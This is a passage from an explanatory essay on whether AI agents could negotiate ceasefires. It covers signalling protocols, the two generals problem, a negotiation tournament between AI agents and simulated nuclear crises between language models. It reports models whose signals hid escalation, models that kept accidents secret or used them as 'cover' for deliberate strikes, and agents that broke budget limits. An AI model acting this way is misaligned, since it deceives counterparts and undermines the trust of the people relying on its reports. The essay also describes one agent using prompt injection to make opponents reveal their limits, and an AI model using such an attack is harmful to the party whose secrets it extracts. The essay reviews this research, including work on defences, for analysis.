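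Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that a side could use false markings, and that rules fail when a side gains enough by breaking them. Submarines in the First World War could not follow prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and the rules gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare.

Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to find out whether such an agreement was feasible. The 2024 CNAS report, which focuses on the United States and China, recommends extending their existing agreements to uncrewed craft, creating standard signals for these craft, and giving each side a way to indicate that it has lost control of one. During a ceasefire, a "lost control" signal could keep a malfunction from restarting the war, but an attacker could also send it to delay the other side's response.

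UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* opposes even the basic model, arguing that China has broken too many promises and that existing collision rules are enough. A more serious problem for a ceasefire is that these measures may work only while relations are fairly calm. War on the Rocks reports that scenario exercises suggest they may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, and Horowitz wrote in 2026 that an autonomous incidents agreement would work best in peacetime. The proposals aim to prevent the first shot, and the channel would have to do more to stop a war that has already begun.

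### From contact to an order

Each agent first has to find the other. The 1972 system gives ships a common radio channel, VHF channel 16, and call signs such as "RUSSIAN WARSHIP". Two enemy agents would need addresses that their governments had exchanged before the war or passed through a third country. Each would need several, because a single known address is easy to jam or attack.

Each side must then establish who is speaking. Anyone can claim over the radio to be a Russian warship, although a captain can often check by looking. Software agents could use digital signatures. Each side keeps a private key for signing its messages and gives the enemy a public key for checking them. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the signer is the key's rightful holder or has the authority to stop any troops. Proving which model wrote the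 message takes special hardware.

The messages need fixed meanings. "Hold fire" could mean stopping all shooting, or launching no new strikes while current ones continue. A usable message would have set fields for the sector, the weapons covered, the start and end times, and any exception for self-defence.

Time limits matter for security as well as planning. An enemy could record a genuine "hold fire" message and send it again a week later, just before an attack. Engineers prevent such replay attacks by giving each message a serial number and an expiry time. Offers should expire too, so that a late acceptance does not leave one side thinking it has a deal. Expiry times work only if the two sides' clocks roughly agree, and jamming can block the satellite signals that keep those clocks accurate.

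An agent's reply should make clear whether it has received, understood, accepted or carried out a message. The naval signal ZL1 covers only receipt and understanding. In a negotiation, an agent that mistook receipt for acceptance could stop its own side's fire while the enemy was still deciding.

Finally, each side has to turn the agreement into orders that its weapons will carry out. The enemy must never be able to command those weapons directly, so the channel should end at a separate gateway, where the side's command system would check that its agent had stayed within its authority before sending orders to the units. Some weapons may be impossible to recall. The 2024 CNAS report mentions loitering munitions, such as the Israeli Harpy, that circle and pick out targets by themselves. Suppose two agents agree in two seconds, but the order takes 40 minutes to reach the most remote unit, which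 could launch a munition just before it arrives. If the munition can circle for two hours, the agents should not promise that all attacks will end sooner than two hours and 40 minutes after the deal.

### What Agent2Agent supplies

Companies have built protocols that let AI agents from different makers work together. A prominent one is Agent2Agent, an open standard that Google announced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. An agent publishes an "agent card", a small file at a web address that lists its skills and explains how to connect and log in. Another agent can then send it a task over an encrypted connection. The receiving agent reports the task's status, such as in progress, awaiting input, completed or rejected.

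This covers many of the basics. Agents can find each other, log in using standard web security, follow a task through numbered messages and keep their internal workings private. Developers can also define their own structured data, so two governments could add a "hold fire" form.

Several other features assume that the participants want to cooperate. A public agent card helps customers find a service, but it would give an enemy a target. Web security relies on login credentials and on certificates issued by companies, and two states at war might not trust the same issuer. The protocol leaves the meaning of ordinary messages to the agents, which often write in plain language. This can lead to disputes and to prompt injection, in which text in a message fools an AI system into treating it as an instruction. A status of "completed" is only the other agent's claim, which a business can check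 by seeing whether its goods arrived. An army cannot easily check whether every enemy battery has received the order to stop.

Older protocols had fixed meanings. Around 2000 a standards body called FIPA defined a language for software agents with message types such as "propose", "refuse" and "accept-proposal". FIPA defined these formally in terms of the agents' beliefs and intentions, so an agent should "inform" another only of what it believes. In *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998), the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected to this general approach because nobody can check a program's beliefs from outside. He wanted messages to create public commitments, so that others could see whether an agent kept them. His approach suits enemies better. A "hold fire" message should commit a side to visible conduct, such as launching nothing from a named sector after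 06:00.

### Why no final acknowledgement is enough

No protocol can remove all doubt about whether a message has arrived. Computer scientists illustrate this with the two generals problem, in which two allied generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy city. They win if they attack together and lose if one attacks alone, but they can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. A ceasefire poses the same problem, except that the danger is in stopping alone.

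Suppose A proposes that both sides stop at 06:00. B receives the message and agrees, but A will not stop until it knows that B has agreed, so B sends an acknowledgement. B cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and if it did not, A will keep firing. A could confirm that it arrived, but then A would not know whether B had received the confirmation, and the sender of each further message would have the same problem.

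More elaborate exchanges cannot solve this either. Suppose a procedure sometimes leads both sides to stop and guarantees that neither stops without the other. Of all the exchanges after which both stop, take one in which the fewest messages arrive. If the last message to arrive had been lost, along with anything sent after it, the side that sent it would have received the same messages and would still stop. By the guarantee, the other side would stop too. Both sides would then have stopped with one fewer message arriving, which contradicts the choice of an exchange with the fewest. The argument fails only if both sides would stop without receiving any messages.

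Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses gave the general explanation in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). A fact is common knowledge if both sides know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds only one level, so no finite number of messages can complete the chain. Halpern and Moses proved that guaranteeing that both sides act at the same moment requires common knowledge, and that a link that may lose messages cannot create it, even if every message arrives. Letting the sides stop at different times does not help, because if each will stop only when it has a guarantee that the other will eventually stop too, neither will ever stop.

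### Repetition, jamming and defaults

In practice, armies can act on a high probability. If each message has a 50% chance of getting through and the failures are independent, the chance that ten copies all fail is

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

or about once in a thousand attempts. If B then sends ten copies of its reply, A ends up without confirmation about twice in a thousand attempts. On a link that loses 90% of messages, A would need 66 copies to bring the risk of total failure below one in a thousand.

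The risk grows with the number of recipients. If a command sends ten copies of a ceasefire order to each of 1,000 units over links that lose half of all messages, there is about a 62% chance that at least one unit misses it. With twenty copies each, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

When an enemy jams the link, message failures are no longer independent. Suppose half of all messages fail because a jammer blocks the link half the time, for an hour at a stretch. Ten copies sent within one minute will nearly always all arrive or all fail, so the risk of total failure is about 50%, rather than the 0.1% it would be if failures were independent. Spreading copies over several hours helps, as does sending them by different routes such as radio, satellite, cable and a neutral country's network. Three routes that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only once in a thousand attempts if their failures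 were independent, but an enemy may attack all three at once.

Governments could agree not to jam the channel. The 1972 agreement bans deliberate interference with ships' communications, and a 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities covers hazardous interference with command networks, defined as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the signals and systems used to control forces (United Nations, 1990). But these are peacetime agreements, and according to the 2024 CNAS report, the United States and China are both likely to concentrate on disrupting each other's communications if they fight. A narrow exception for one ceasefire frequency might be easier to keep than a general ban, since each side would need that frequency to stop the war.

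The harm from a missing message also depends on what a weapon does when it receives none. A weapon that keeps firing by default may break the truce if it misses the ceasefire order, but one whose permission to fire expires unless its own commanders renew it will stop. Two governments could agree beforehand that permissions on both sides will expire at 06:00. Both would then stop without any last-minute message, which is the one case that the two generals proof does not rule out. But neither could be sure that the other had not secretly renewed its permissions.

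Holding fire by default also gives the enemy a new reason to jam communications. Suppose a unit that misses a message causes its side a loss of 100 if it fires when it should have stopped, and a loss of 5 if it sits idle when it should be fighting. If one message in a thousand fails, the expected loss per unit is 0.1 when units fire by default and 0.005 when they hold. But if the enemy can cut off half of the units whenever it wants to advance, the expected loss from holding rises to 2.5. Commanders would therefore probably insist that units that have lost contact may still defend themselves. The "shoot-second" posture allows this, though a faulty sensor could then make a unit fire when nothing has attacked it. Holding fire by default is safest for a short pause in one sector, where an enemy has less to gain from jamming.

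### Machine speed and the human hotline

The main argument for connecting the machines directly is that people may be too slow. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre warned of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons react to each other and escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene. He compared it to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down sharply within minutes before they largely recovered. Stock exchanges can stop trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but no outside authority can halt a war in the same way. If two systems exchanged fire once a second and their governments needed ten minutes to reach each other, there would be 600 exchanges before the governments made contact.

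Scharre and Horowitz later made the related point that ending a war could become much harder if machines fight faster than people can respond. They warned that competition could push armies towards such speeds even if none wanted them. Neither concluded that machines should negotiate, and they proposed rules, consultation between armed forces and possibly a hotline. Most drones still have human operators, so the argument applies more to future wars than present ones.

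Human judgement can catch errors that automatic systems would act on. Horowitz cites the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack in 1983. Petrov judged it a false alarm and reported a malfunction. An agent that trusted the same sensor might have quickly sent the other side a correctly formatted message saying that it was retaliating.

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's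 Greek-language report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a direct way to warn the other side promptly of serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the two countries also expected to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

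*US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the American broadcaster Voice of America, includes experts' suggestions for how a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger for using it. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. He expects technical staff to run the channel. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. These plans concern accidents and misuse, and none would let two AI agents agree to a ceasefire.

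A human hotline can also fail for political reasons. The 2024 CNAS report found that China often rejected American efforts to restore military links and seemed to treat contact as a reward for good behaviour. The line may therefore be least available in the kind of crisis the two sides built it for.

If fire between autonomous systems passed a set threshold, both sides' systems could stop automatically for 15 minutes while their governments used the hotline. The machines would exchange only a few fixed signals, leaving any negotiation to the governments. The governments would need to agree beforehand on the threshold and on what happens if the 15 minutes run out before anyone answers the hotline.

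## A tournament of 180,000 negotiations between AI agents

A few fixed signals might stop the shooting for 15 minutes, but a longer ceasefire needs terms, such as which sectors it covers and when it ends. Whether AI agents can bargain over terms is easier to test in commerce, where Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use them for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other about 180,000 times.

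### How the tournament worked

The MIT competition was based on Axelrod's 1980 tournament, in which experts submitted strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Entrants submitted a prompt, a set of instructions written in ordinary language. Every prompt ran on the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini. The organisers told the model to act as if it had never learned anything about negotiation and to follow the entrant's advice, so that differences in results would come from the prompts.

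Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp. In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a table, a scenario their authors had not seen. The 197 agents in the final bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. Each agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles, for a total of 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations per scenario.

In the chair scenario, the buyer could get a similar chair from a shop for $120, and the seller could sell the chair back to the shop for $40. The bargaining range was therefore $80 wide, but 32% of these negotiations ended without a deal. Each failure wasted $80, so pairs lost about $26 on average.

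In one published failure, a seller called "The Art of the Deal" had a prompt that told it to use ruthless tactics. The buyer offered $120, the most it could sensibly pay. The seller held out for $140, so the buyer went to the shop and the seller was left with its $40 alternative. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from this seller. One entrant's prompt told its agent to be the worst negotiator possible, so the failure rate reflects the entrants' prompts as well as the model.

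The rental and job talks covered several issues that mattered more to one side than to the other, so the agents could gain by trading concessions. Each agent earned up to 3,500 points for the terms it obtained, or 500 if there was no deal. The organisers added both sides' points to measure the value created, counted messages, and had each agent rate how satisfied it was with the other. Agents reached a deal in 69% of the job talks and 63% of the rental talks.

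### Warmth, dominance and preparation

To find out what helped, Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). One of the researchers scored a fifth of the prompts by hand and largely agreed with the model's scores.

Warm agents reached more deals in every scenario. By the paper's rounded figures, 50 extra points of warmth would raise a 68% deal rate to about 78%. In the rental talks, an agent with that much more warmth scored about 226 points higher, compared with an average score of 1,900. This advantage came entirely from reaching deals more often. Among rental talks that ended in a deal, the warmer agent earned about 90 points less.

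Dominance had no clear effect on whether agents reached a deal. When they did, an agent with 50 extra points of dominance did about $4 better on the chair and 28 points better on the job contract, with no clear gain on the table or the rental contract. These effects were modest, and warmth and dominance together explained about 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned. The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways.

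The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared before it made an offer. Its prompt included instructions to work through its role, its goals, the importance of each issue, the other side's likely priorities and when it should walk away, then to write a concession plan and hide this reasoning from its counterpart. NegoMate earned the most points in the multi-issue talks and came second in how satisfied its counterparts were.

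NegoMate still made mistakes that would be serious in a ceasefire. In one published exchange over the chair, the buyer had just lowered its offer from $100 to $90. NegoMate said it accepted $100, then asked for $110 in its next message. The two eventually settled on $100, but in a ceasefire negotiation, an army might already have stopped firing because of the first message.

The tournament also did not isolate the effect of preparation, since NegoMate's prompt differed from the others in many ways. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested a related idea more directly by requiring agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession before making an offer. Individual moves looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Agents given information about the other side's preferences understood it well but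 still did not reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely decided the terms, so an enemy would benefit from starting with an extreme demand.

### Do agents agree too readily?

The failed chair talks suggest that agents can be too stubborn, but a study of another model suggests they can also reveal too much. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over a single item without knowing each other's limits. The copies traded in about 92% of cases. Economists have shown that when buyer and seller both hide their limits, rational bargainers must miss some worthwhile deals. In economic models of similar negotiations, their success rate cannot exceed about 74%. Agents that exceed this rate may be guarding their private information less carefully than a rational bargainer would.

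Early versions of these agents also compromised on their minimum price, sometimes treating it as a target. Deng and colleagues had to repeat in the prompt that the minimum was absolute, which removed the problem except in very rare cases. An agent authorized to agree to a 48-hour ceasefire should never be able to agree to 72 hours. Ordinary software could enforce such a limit by blocking any offer outside it, which is safer than relying on the model to obey.

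*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) supports the worry about soft agents. Its agents based on GPT-4o could earn as much as people, but did so by making concessions and looking for offers the other side would accept. Statistical agents built for the game earned more. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) cites work by Zhu and colleagues on consumer markets that found both kinds of error: some agents broke their users' budget limits, and others deadlocked although a deal would have benefited both sides. Language models therefore don't seem to agree too readily in general. Their readiness depends heavily on the model and the prompt, and a government would have to measure it for its own agent.

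GPT-4o-mini is also an old, weak model. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes it as prone to erratic offers, such as when a buyer lowered its offer from $480 to $450 and then went back to $480. Researchers disagree on whether stronger models bargain better. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four leading models with human negotiators and found that stronger models did not bargain better. PieArena's developers claim in a LessWrong post that their agents outperform trained Yale MBAs. Both could be right if the gains come from the software around the model.

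### An offer that carries an attack

Inject+Voss, which came second in value claimed, hardly bargained. It used prompt injection, sending opposing agents a misleading request that got them to disclose the worst terms they would accept, and then held them to those terms. In one published exchange, the buyer disclosed its $120 limit and paid exactly that, so the seller captured the whole $80 range. Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction.

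The attack works because a language model receives both its principal's instructions and its opponent's messages as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Walsh points out in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a human negotiator would probably find the request absurd. The attack may have been easier in this tournament because every agent ran on the same model, so a trick that worked on one was likely to work on many.

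The danger is greater between enemies. A shop that cheats may lose customers, but a state at war has little goodwill to lose and can assign a whole intelligence service to finding a message that works. An agent has to read the other side's offers to negotiate, and any of them could contain an attack. In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, A would accept anything above 50 and B would concede up to 70. If B's message gets A's agent to reveal A's minimum, B can offer 51 and keep 49, instead of the 40 it would get by splitting the range evenly. An attack might also make A's agent accept terms that A never authorised, or reveal where A's forces are weak.

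Private information is one of the things that prevents a deal, so a forced disclosure might at first help to end the war. A minimum that leaks by accident is more believable than one that a side announces. But once both sides know about the attack, each can give its agent a false minimum to leak. B would then have no more reason to believe the leaked figure than an ordinary claim.

### Keeping secrets away from the reader

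The simplest defence is to tell the agent not to reveal its limits. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests this with cases such as a used-car sale. The agent may ask for $15,000 but must not disclose that its principal would accept $12,000, while a hostile buyer presses for the lowest price over several turns. Such tests are useful, but the agent's prompt still contains both the secret and the instruction to protect it.

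Defences of this kind have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them, as an enemy army would. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

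A stronger approach is to restrict what a message can contain. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, an agent could only make an offer, make a counteroffer, accept, reject or end the conversation, and software removed its private reasoning before passing the message on. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) proposes a way to restrict messages that arrive as free text. A language model converts each incoming message into a fixed form. Ordinary software then checks that every entry comes from an approved vocabulary and has the right type, and replaces any remaining free text with a meaningless label. A second filter, which the outside agent cannot reach, limits the private data the negotiating agent can see.

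Fixed forms leave no room for the friendliness that helped the MIT agents reach deals. This may not matter much, because Deng and colleagues told their agents to be aggressive and gave them no way to exchange pleasantries, yet those agents traded far more often than the MIT agents did. The bigger drawback is that a form can only express terms that somebody thought of beforehand. If it only has fields for sectors and times, an agent cannot use it to offer a prisoner exchange.

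An army can also keep the secret out of the component that reads the enemy's text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes a system along these lines. One model plans the work from the user's request alone, a second reads untrusted text but cannot take any action, and ordinary software controls where each piece of data may go. The system completed 77% of a standard set of office tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a small loss for an army to accept, although booking meetings and sending payments are much simpler than negotiating with an enemy.

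Even if the component that reads B's offers has no access to A's minimum, B can still work it out, though more slowly. The reading component might pass each offer to a separate program, which holds the minimum and answers only "yes" or "no". If B can test as many offers as it likes without being bound by them, it can halve the possibilities each time and find a minimum between 1 and 100 in seven tries. The remedy is to limit how many offers each side may make and to make every offer binding once the other side accepts it, so that B risks having to honour an offer it meant only as a probe.

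### From chairs to ceasefires

The MIT agents had advantages that negotiators in a war would lack. The organisers had listed the issues and, in the multi-issue talks, told each agent how many points every outcome was worth. Governments would have to write such a table themselves, making decisions such as how many hours without fire are worth one withdrawn battery. They may disagree internally about these values, and the finished table would be a prime target for enemy spies.

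The agents' alternatives also stayed fixed while they talked. The shop's price was $120 throughout. In a war, the alternative to a deal is further fighting, and either side can change its prospects during the negotiation. Suppose A and B are about to settle on 58 for A when A captures a position that raises its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7. The bargaining range moves from 50–70 to 60–80, and A will no longer accept 58. If A expects such a gain, it has a reason to prolong the talks.

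The tournament barely penalized agents for delay, apart from a score that rewarded using fewer messages. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, uses a stricter measure that reduces the value of a deal for every round it takes. Its benchmark is a model in which rational agents settle within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both. Reducing the value each round is closer to a war, where people die between offers. When Deng and colleagues told an agent to close quickly even at a slightly worse price, the price shifted. In a war, the side suffering more from the fighting would be under more pressure to settle and would probably get worse terms.

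The MIT deals also counted in full as soon as the agents agreed. No agent had to deliver a chair afterward, whereas the parties to a ceasefire may have to withdraw troops. Each pair met only once per role and scenario, so Inject+Voss never faced an opponent that remembered the trick. Enemies negotiating a series of local pauses would remember, and if an agent exploited the first talks, the other side might refuse to hold more.

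## Simulated nuclear crises between language models

In the MIT tournament, an agent's only alternative to a deal was to walk away. Agents acting for two armies could also attack, so simulated wars are a closer test of whether they would agree to stop fighting. In 2024, Rivera and co-authors ran wargames between invented nations and found that most language models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use (recounted in Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*). Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, simulated 90 crises with older models and found that they accepted more civilian harm in later turns than in early ones.

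Payne of King's College London published a more detailed study, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. Three newer models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and their options included proposing a ceasefire.

### How the game worked

The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led invented states loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had the stronger nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

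In each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's honesty, predicted the opponent's next move, and then declared a signal of what it would do and privately chose an action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the turn was over. Signals could therefore build or damage a model's reputation, but the two models could not use them to agree to stop in the same turn.

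The actions formed a ladder of 30 options. Payne showed the models only descriptions of the options but gave each one a number for scoring. Returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions was 0, all-out conventional war was 100, a first tactical nuclear strike was 450 and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities was 1,000. Eight conciliatory options had negative numbers, down to complete surrender at −95. Stopping military activities and proposing a ceasefire was −15.

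### The ceasefire nobody proposed

No model chose the ceasefire option or any of the other seven conciliatory ones. The mildest action any model took was returning to the start line, which made up 6.9% of all choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The closest thing to a truce was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself in a scenario about alliances. Neither copy went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. One side slowly lost territory over the full 40 turns, whereas the game between two copies of Claude ended in seven.

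Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models thought any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules of the game rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side with the higher-numbered action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, so a side that stopped fighting alone lost ground. A big enough lead won the game outright, and if time ran out, the side with more territory won. A mutual ceasefire (−15) did not end the game. It left territory unchanged, but so did both sides choosing all-out conventional war.

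In Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma, players score higher when both hold back than when both attack. In Payne's game, mutual restraint and mutual attack both left the territory unchanged, so even very patient players had no reason to keep a truce. There was also no bargaining range, because losses from fighting did not count towards the result. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, which affected later turns, but a side got no credit at the end for the troops it had saved. Payne describes the contest as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, which leaves the two agents nothing to agree on.

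The ceasefire option was also riskier than a real offer. A model that chose it stopped its own operations in the same move, without knowing what the other side would do. In a real negotiation, both sides can keep fighting until an agreed hour. A model could suggest a conditional truce in its public statement, but the rules had no way to turn an offer and an acceptance into an agreement.

The scenario texts pushed the models in the same direction. One, about a contest over mineral deposits, included the line "there is no partial victory, winner takes all". In another, defeat would mean prison or execution for the leadership. In a third, the side that struck first would probably survive, and hesitation would bring annihilation. An agent that made concessions under these instructions would arguably have been disloyal to its principal.

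Some evidence suggests that a fixed list of options can hide a model's willingness to make deals. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, asked eight models to advise governments in 151 nuclear scenarios. The arms-control questions allowed only two answers, to cooperate or not, and two of the models declined to cooperate about 70% of the time. The researchers then repeated some of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra option and let the models write their own proposal. In arms control, the models chose this option in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. The sample is small, but most ceasefires are also conditional, and Payne's models had no option to propose their own terms.

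Payne's result is therefore weak evidence that language models would refuse a ceasefire that benefits both sides. It is better evidence that the danger of nuclear war will not by itself make them stop when their instructions reward only winning.

### What the signals were worth

Payne reports that about 70% of signals matched the action that followed. The rate was 75% for GPT-5.2, 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini. These figures are generous because he counted a match whenever the signal and the action were within 50 points of each other. Formal diplomatic protests were worth 3 points and border incursions 50, so a model could announce a protest, which would not break a ceasefire, then send troops across the border, which would, and still count as consistent.

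Claude's signals were least reliable for serious actions. Its actions below 200 points matched its signals 84% of the time, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 points, and 60% of those above 500, went further than it had signaled. Payne sees a deliberate strategy of building trust at low stakes and exploiting it later. Part of the pattern may come from his grouping actions by severity, since any inconsistent player's most extreme actions will tend to exceed its signals. Either way, an opponent that relied on Claude's signals would usually have underestimated its largest attacks. The opponents could see the last five turns of signals and actions, but by Payne's account they did not adjust.

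A model's past restraint was also a poor guide to what it would do when it was about to lose. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually promised restraint and practised it, and its opponents took territory because they expected little resistance. In one game with a deadline, against Gemini, it signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but launched only a conventional assault. Gemini then cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through and predicted a conventional mobilisation, but on turn 19 GPT-5.2, facing defeat, chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes.

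Threats rarely reduced the fighting either. Opponents took a milder action in the next turn after 27% of 285 explicit conditional threats. In the paper, opponents de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear-level actions, including threats. For actual nuclear use, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 out of 28) in another. King's College London's web page about the study, *shall we play a game*, applies the 25% figure to tactical nuclear strikes.

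### Accidents that looked like attacks

Payne also built in accidents. Any action of 125 points or more, the level at which nuclear threats began, had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of going wrong, depending on the model's own estimate of the risk of miscalculation. An accident moved the action one to three steps up the ladder. The affected model was told that the escalation was unintended, while the opponent saw only the result.

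Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. Strategic nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation that an accident raised to strategic nuclear war. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, bases a deliberately suspicious headline on this two-to-one count to make readers scrutinize the other headlines about the study.

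The game prompted the affected models to consider telling the other side about the accident, but none did. Some tried to exploit the accident instead. Claude wrote that its accident "may actually provide cover" for a nuclear move it was making on purpose, and Gemini planned to use the reputation for recklessness its accident had given it. The opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances.

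Suspicion may often have been the right response, though. Suppose each action has a 10% chance of an accident, and the opponent deliberately exceeds its signals 60% of the time. When it goes further than it announced, the chance that this was an accident is

0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.10/0.64,

or about 16%. If the opponent deliberately exceeds its signals only 2% of the time, the chance is 0.10/0.118, or about 85%. An honest record therefore has a practical use in a ceasefire, because it makes a real accident believable.

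The game's records may have added to the suspicion. The software kept a lasting list of each side's nuclear-level actions that went far beyond what that side had signalled, and showed the list to the other side under the heading "significant past deceptions". A large accident would presumably have appeared on the list too.

Even if a model had admitted an accident, the admission alone would have been weak evidence, because a deliberate attacker could have said the same thing. The model could have supported its story by returning to the start line on the next turn and accepting the loss of territory. Like the German soldier who climbed back onto the parapet to apologise, it would have taken a risk that an attacker would prefer to avoid. A real agent might also hand over its weapon logs, if the enemy had a way to check them.

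Accidents could happen only at 125 points or above, so two sides that stayed below that level could never have one. The game therefore does not test whether a ceasefire would survive an accident. That situation is closer to the false alarms in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Deadlines

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline beyond the 40-turn limit. The other 12 had to end within 12 to 20 turns. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight with one. Claude won six of six without a deadline and two of six with one. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. On the last turn of the minerals contest, it was behind Claude and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It then launched a nuclear strike and won.

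The number of games is small, and if deadlines had made no difference, there would still have been about a 3% chance that GPT-5.2's six losses would include all four games without a deadline. The games also had different stories. Those without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers, while several of those with deadlines involved winner-takes-all stakes or a threat to the state's existence. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. He mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline, but gives no count.

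Jensen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, and their results make it less likely that frightening language was the whole cause. When they added sentences to a scenario saying that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the share of GPT-5.2's answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons rose by only 4.2 percentage points. However, a single multiple-choice question puts less pressure on a model than a long game it is losing.

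Chupilkin's simpler experiment tests how agents behave when they know when the game will end. All of his games had a limit of ten rounds, and he varied only whether he told the agents about it. Anthropic's Sonnet, the most peaceful of his four models, never attacked when it didn't know the limit, but all of its games ended in an attack when it did. Across all four models, 60 of the 80 games with a known limit ended in the first round, and only one reached the tenth before an attack. The agents often reasoned backwards from the last round to the first.

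In Payne's games, the danger came from the losing side, which had little left to lose as time ran out. A ceasefire with a fixed end could face both problems. A deadline for the talks might also be risky when one agent expects to be much worse off if they fail.

### Talking, and adding a third party

Chupilkin's message channel made conflict less common, but the timing of the attacks suggests that the content of the messages had little to do with it. By his description, agents could read each other's messages only from the following round, yet 33 of the 34 conflicts in the version with messages began in the first round. Without the channel, 51 of the 80 games ended in a first-round attack, so nearly all of the reduction in conflict came before any agent had read a message.

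After the first round, the message channel made no visible difference. Of the pairs that survived that round, 46 of 47 with messages stayed at peace to the end, compared with 28 of 29 without them. Perhaps the agents held back in the first round because they expected to talk, or because the instructions asked them to write something the other side would see. If so, opening a channel before fighting starts might matter more than the messages sent later.

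Some messages resembled armistice terms. One GPT-5 agent proposed that neither side should attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND", much like the agreed warning in Article 36 of the Hague Regulations. But an agent whose opponent broke this promise would have had no later round in which to retaliate. In another GPT-5 game, one agent proposed cooperation while the other announced that it was attacking immediately.

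Adding a third agent made peace harder to keep. The share of games that ended in conflict rose from 65% to 81.3%, and more than one agent attacked in 51 of the 65 three-player conflicts. Sonnet had kept the peace in every two-player game without a known end, but 30% of its three-player games ended in conflict. Each agent now had to trust two others, and either of them could end the game.

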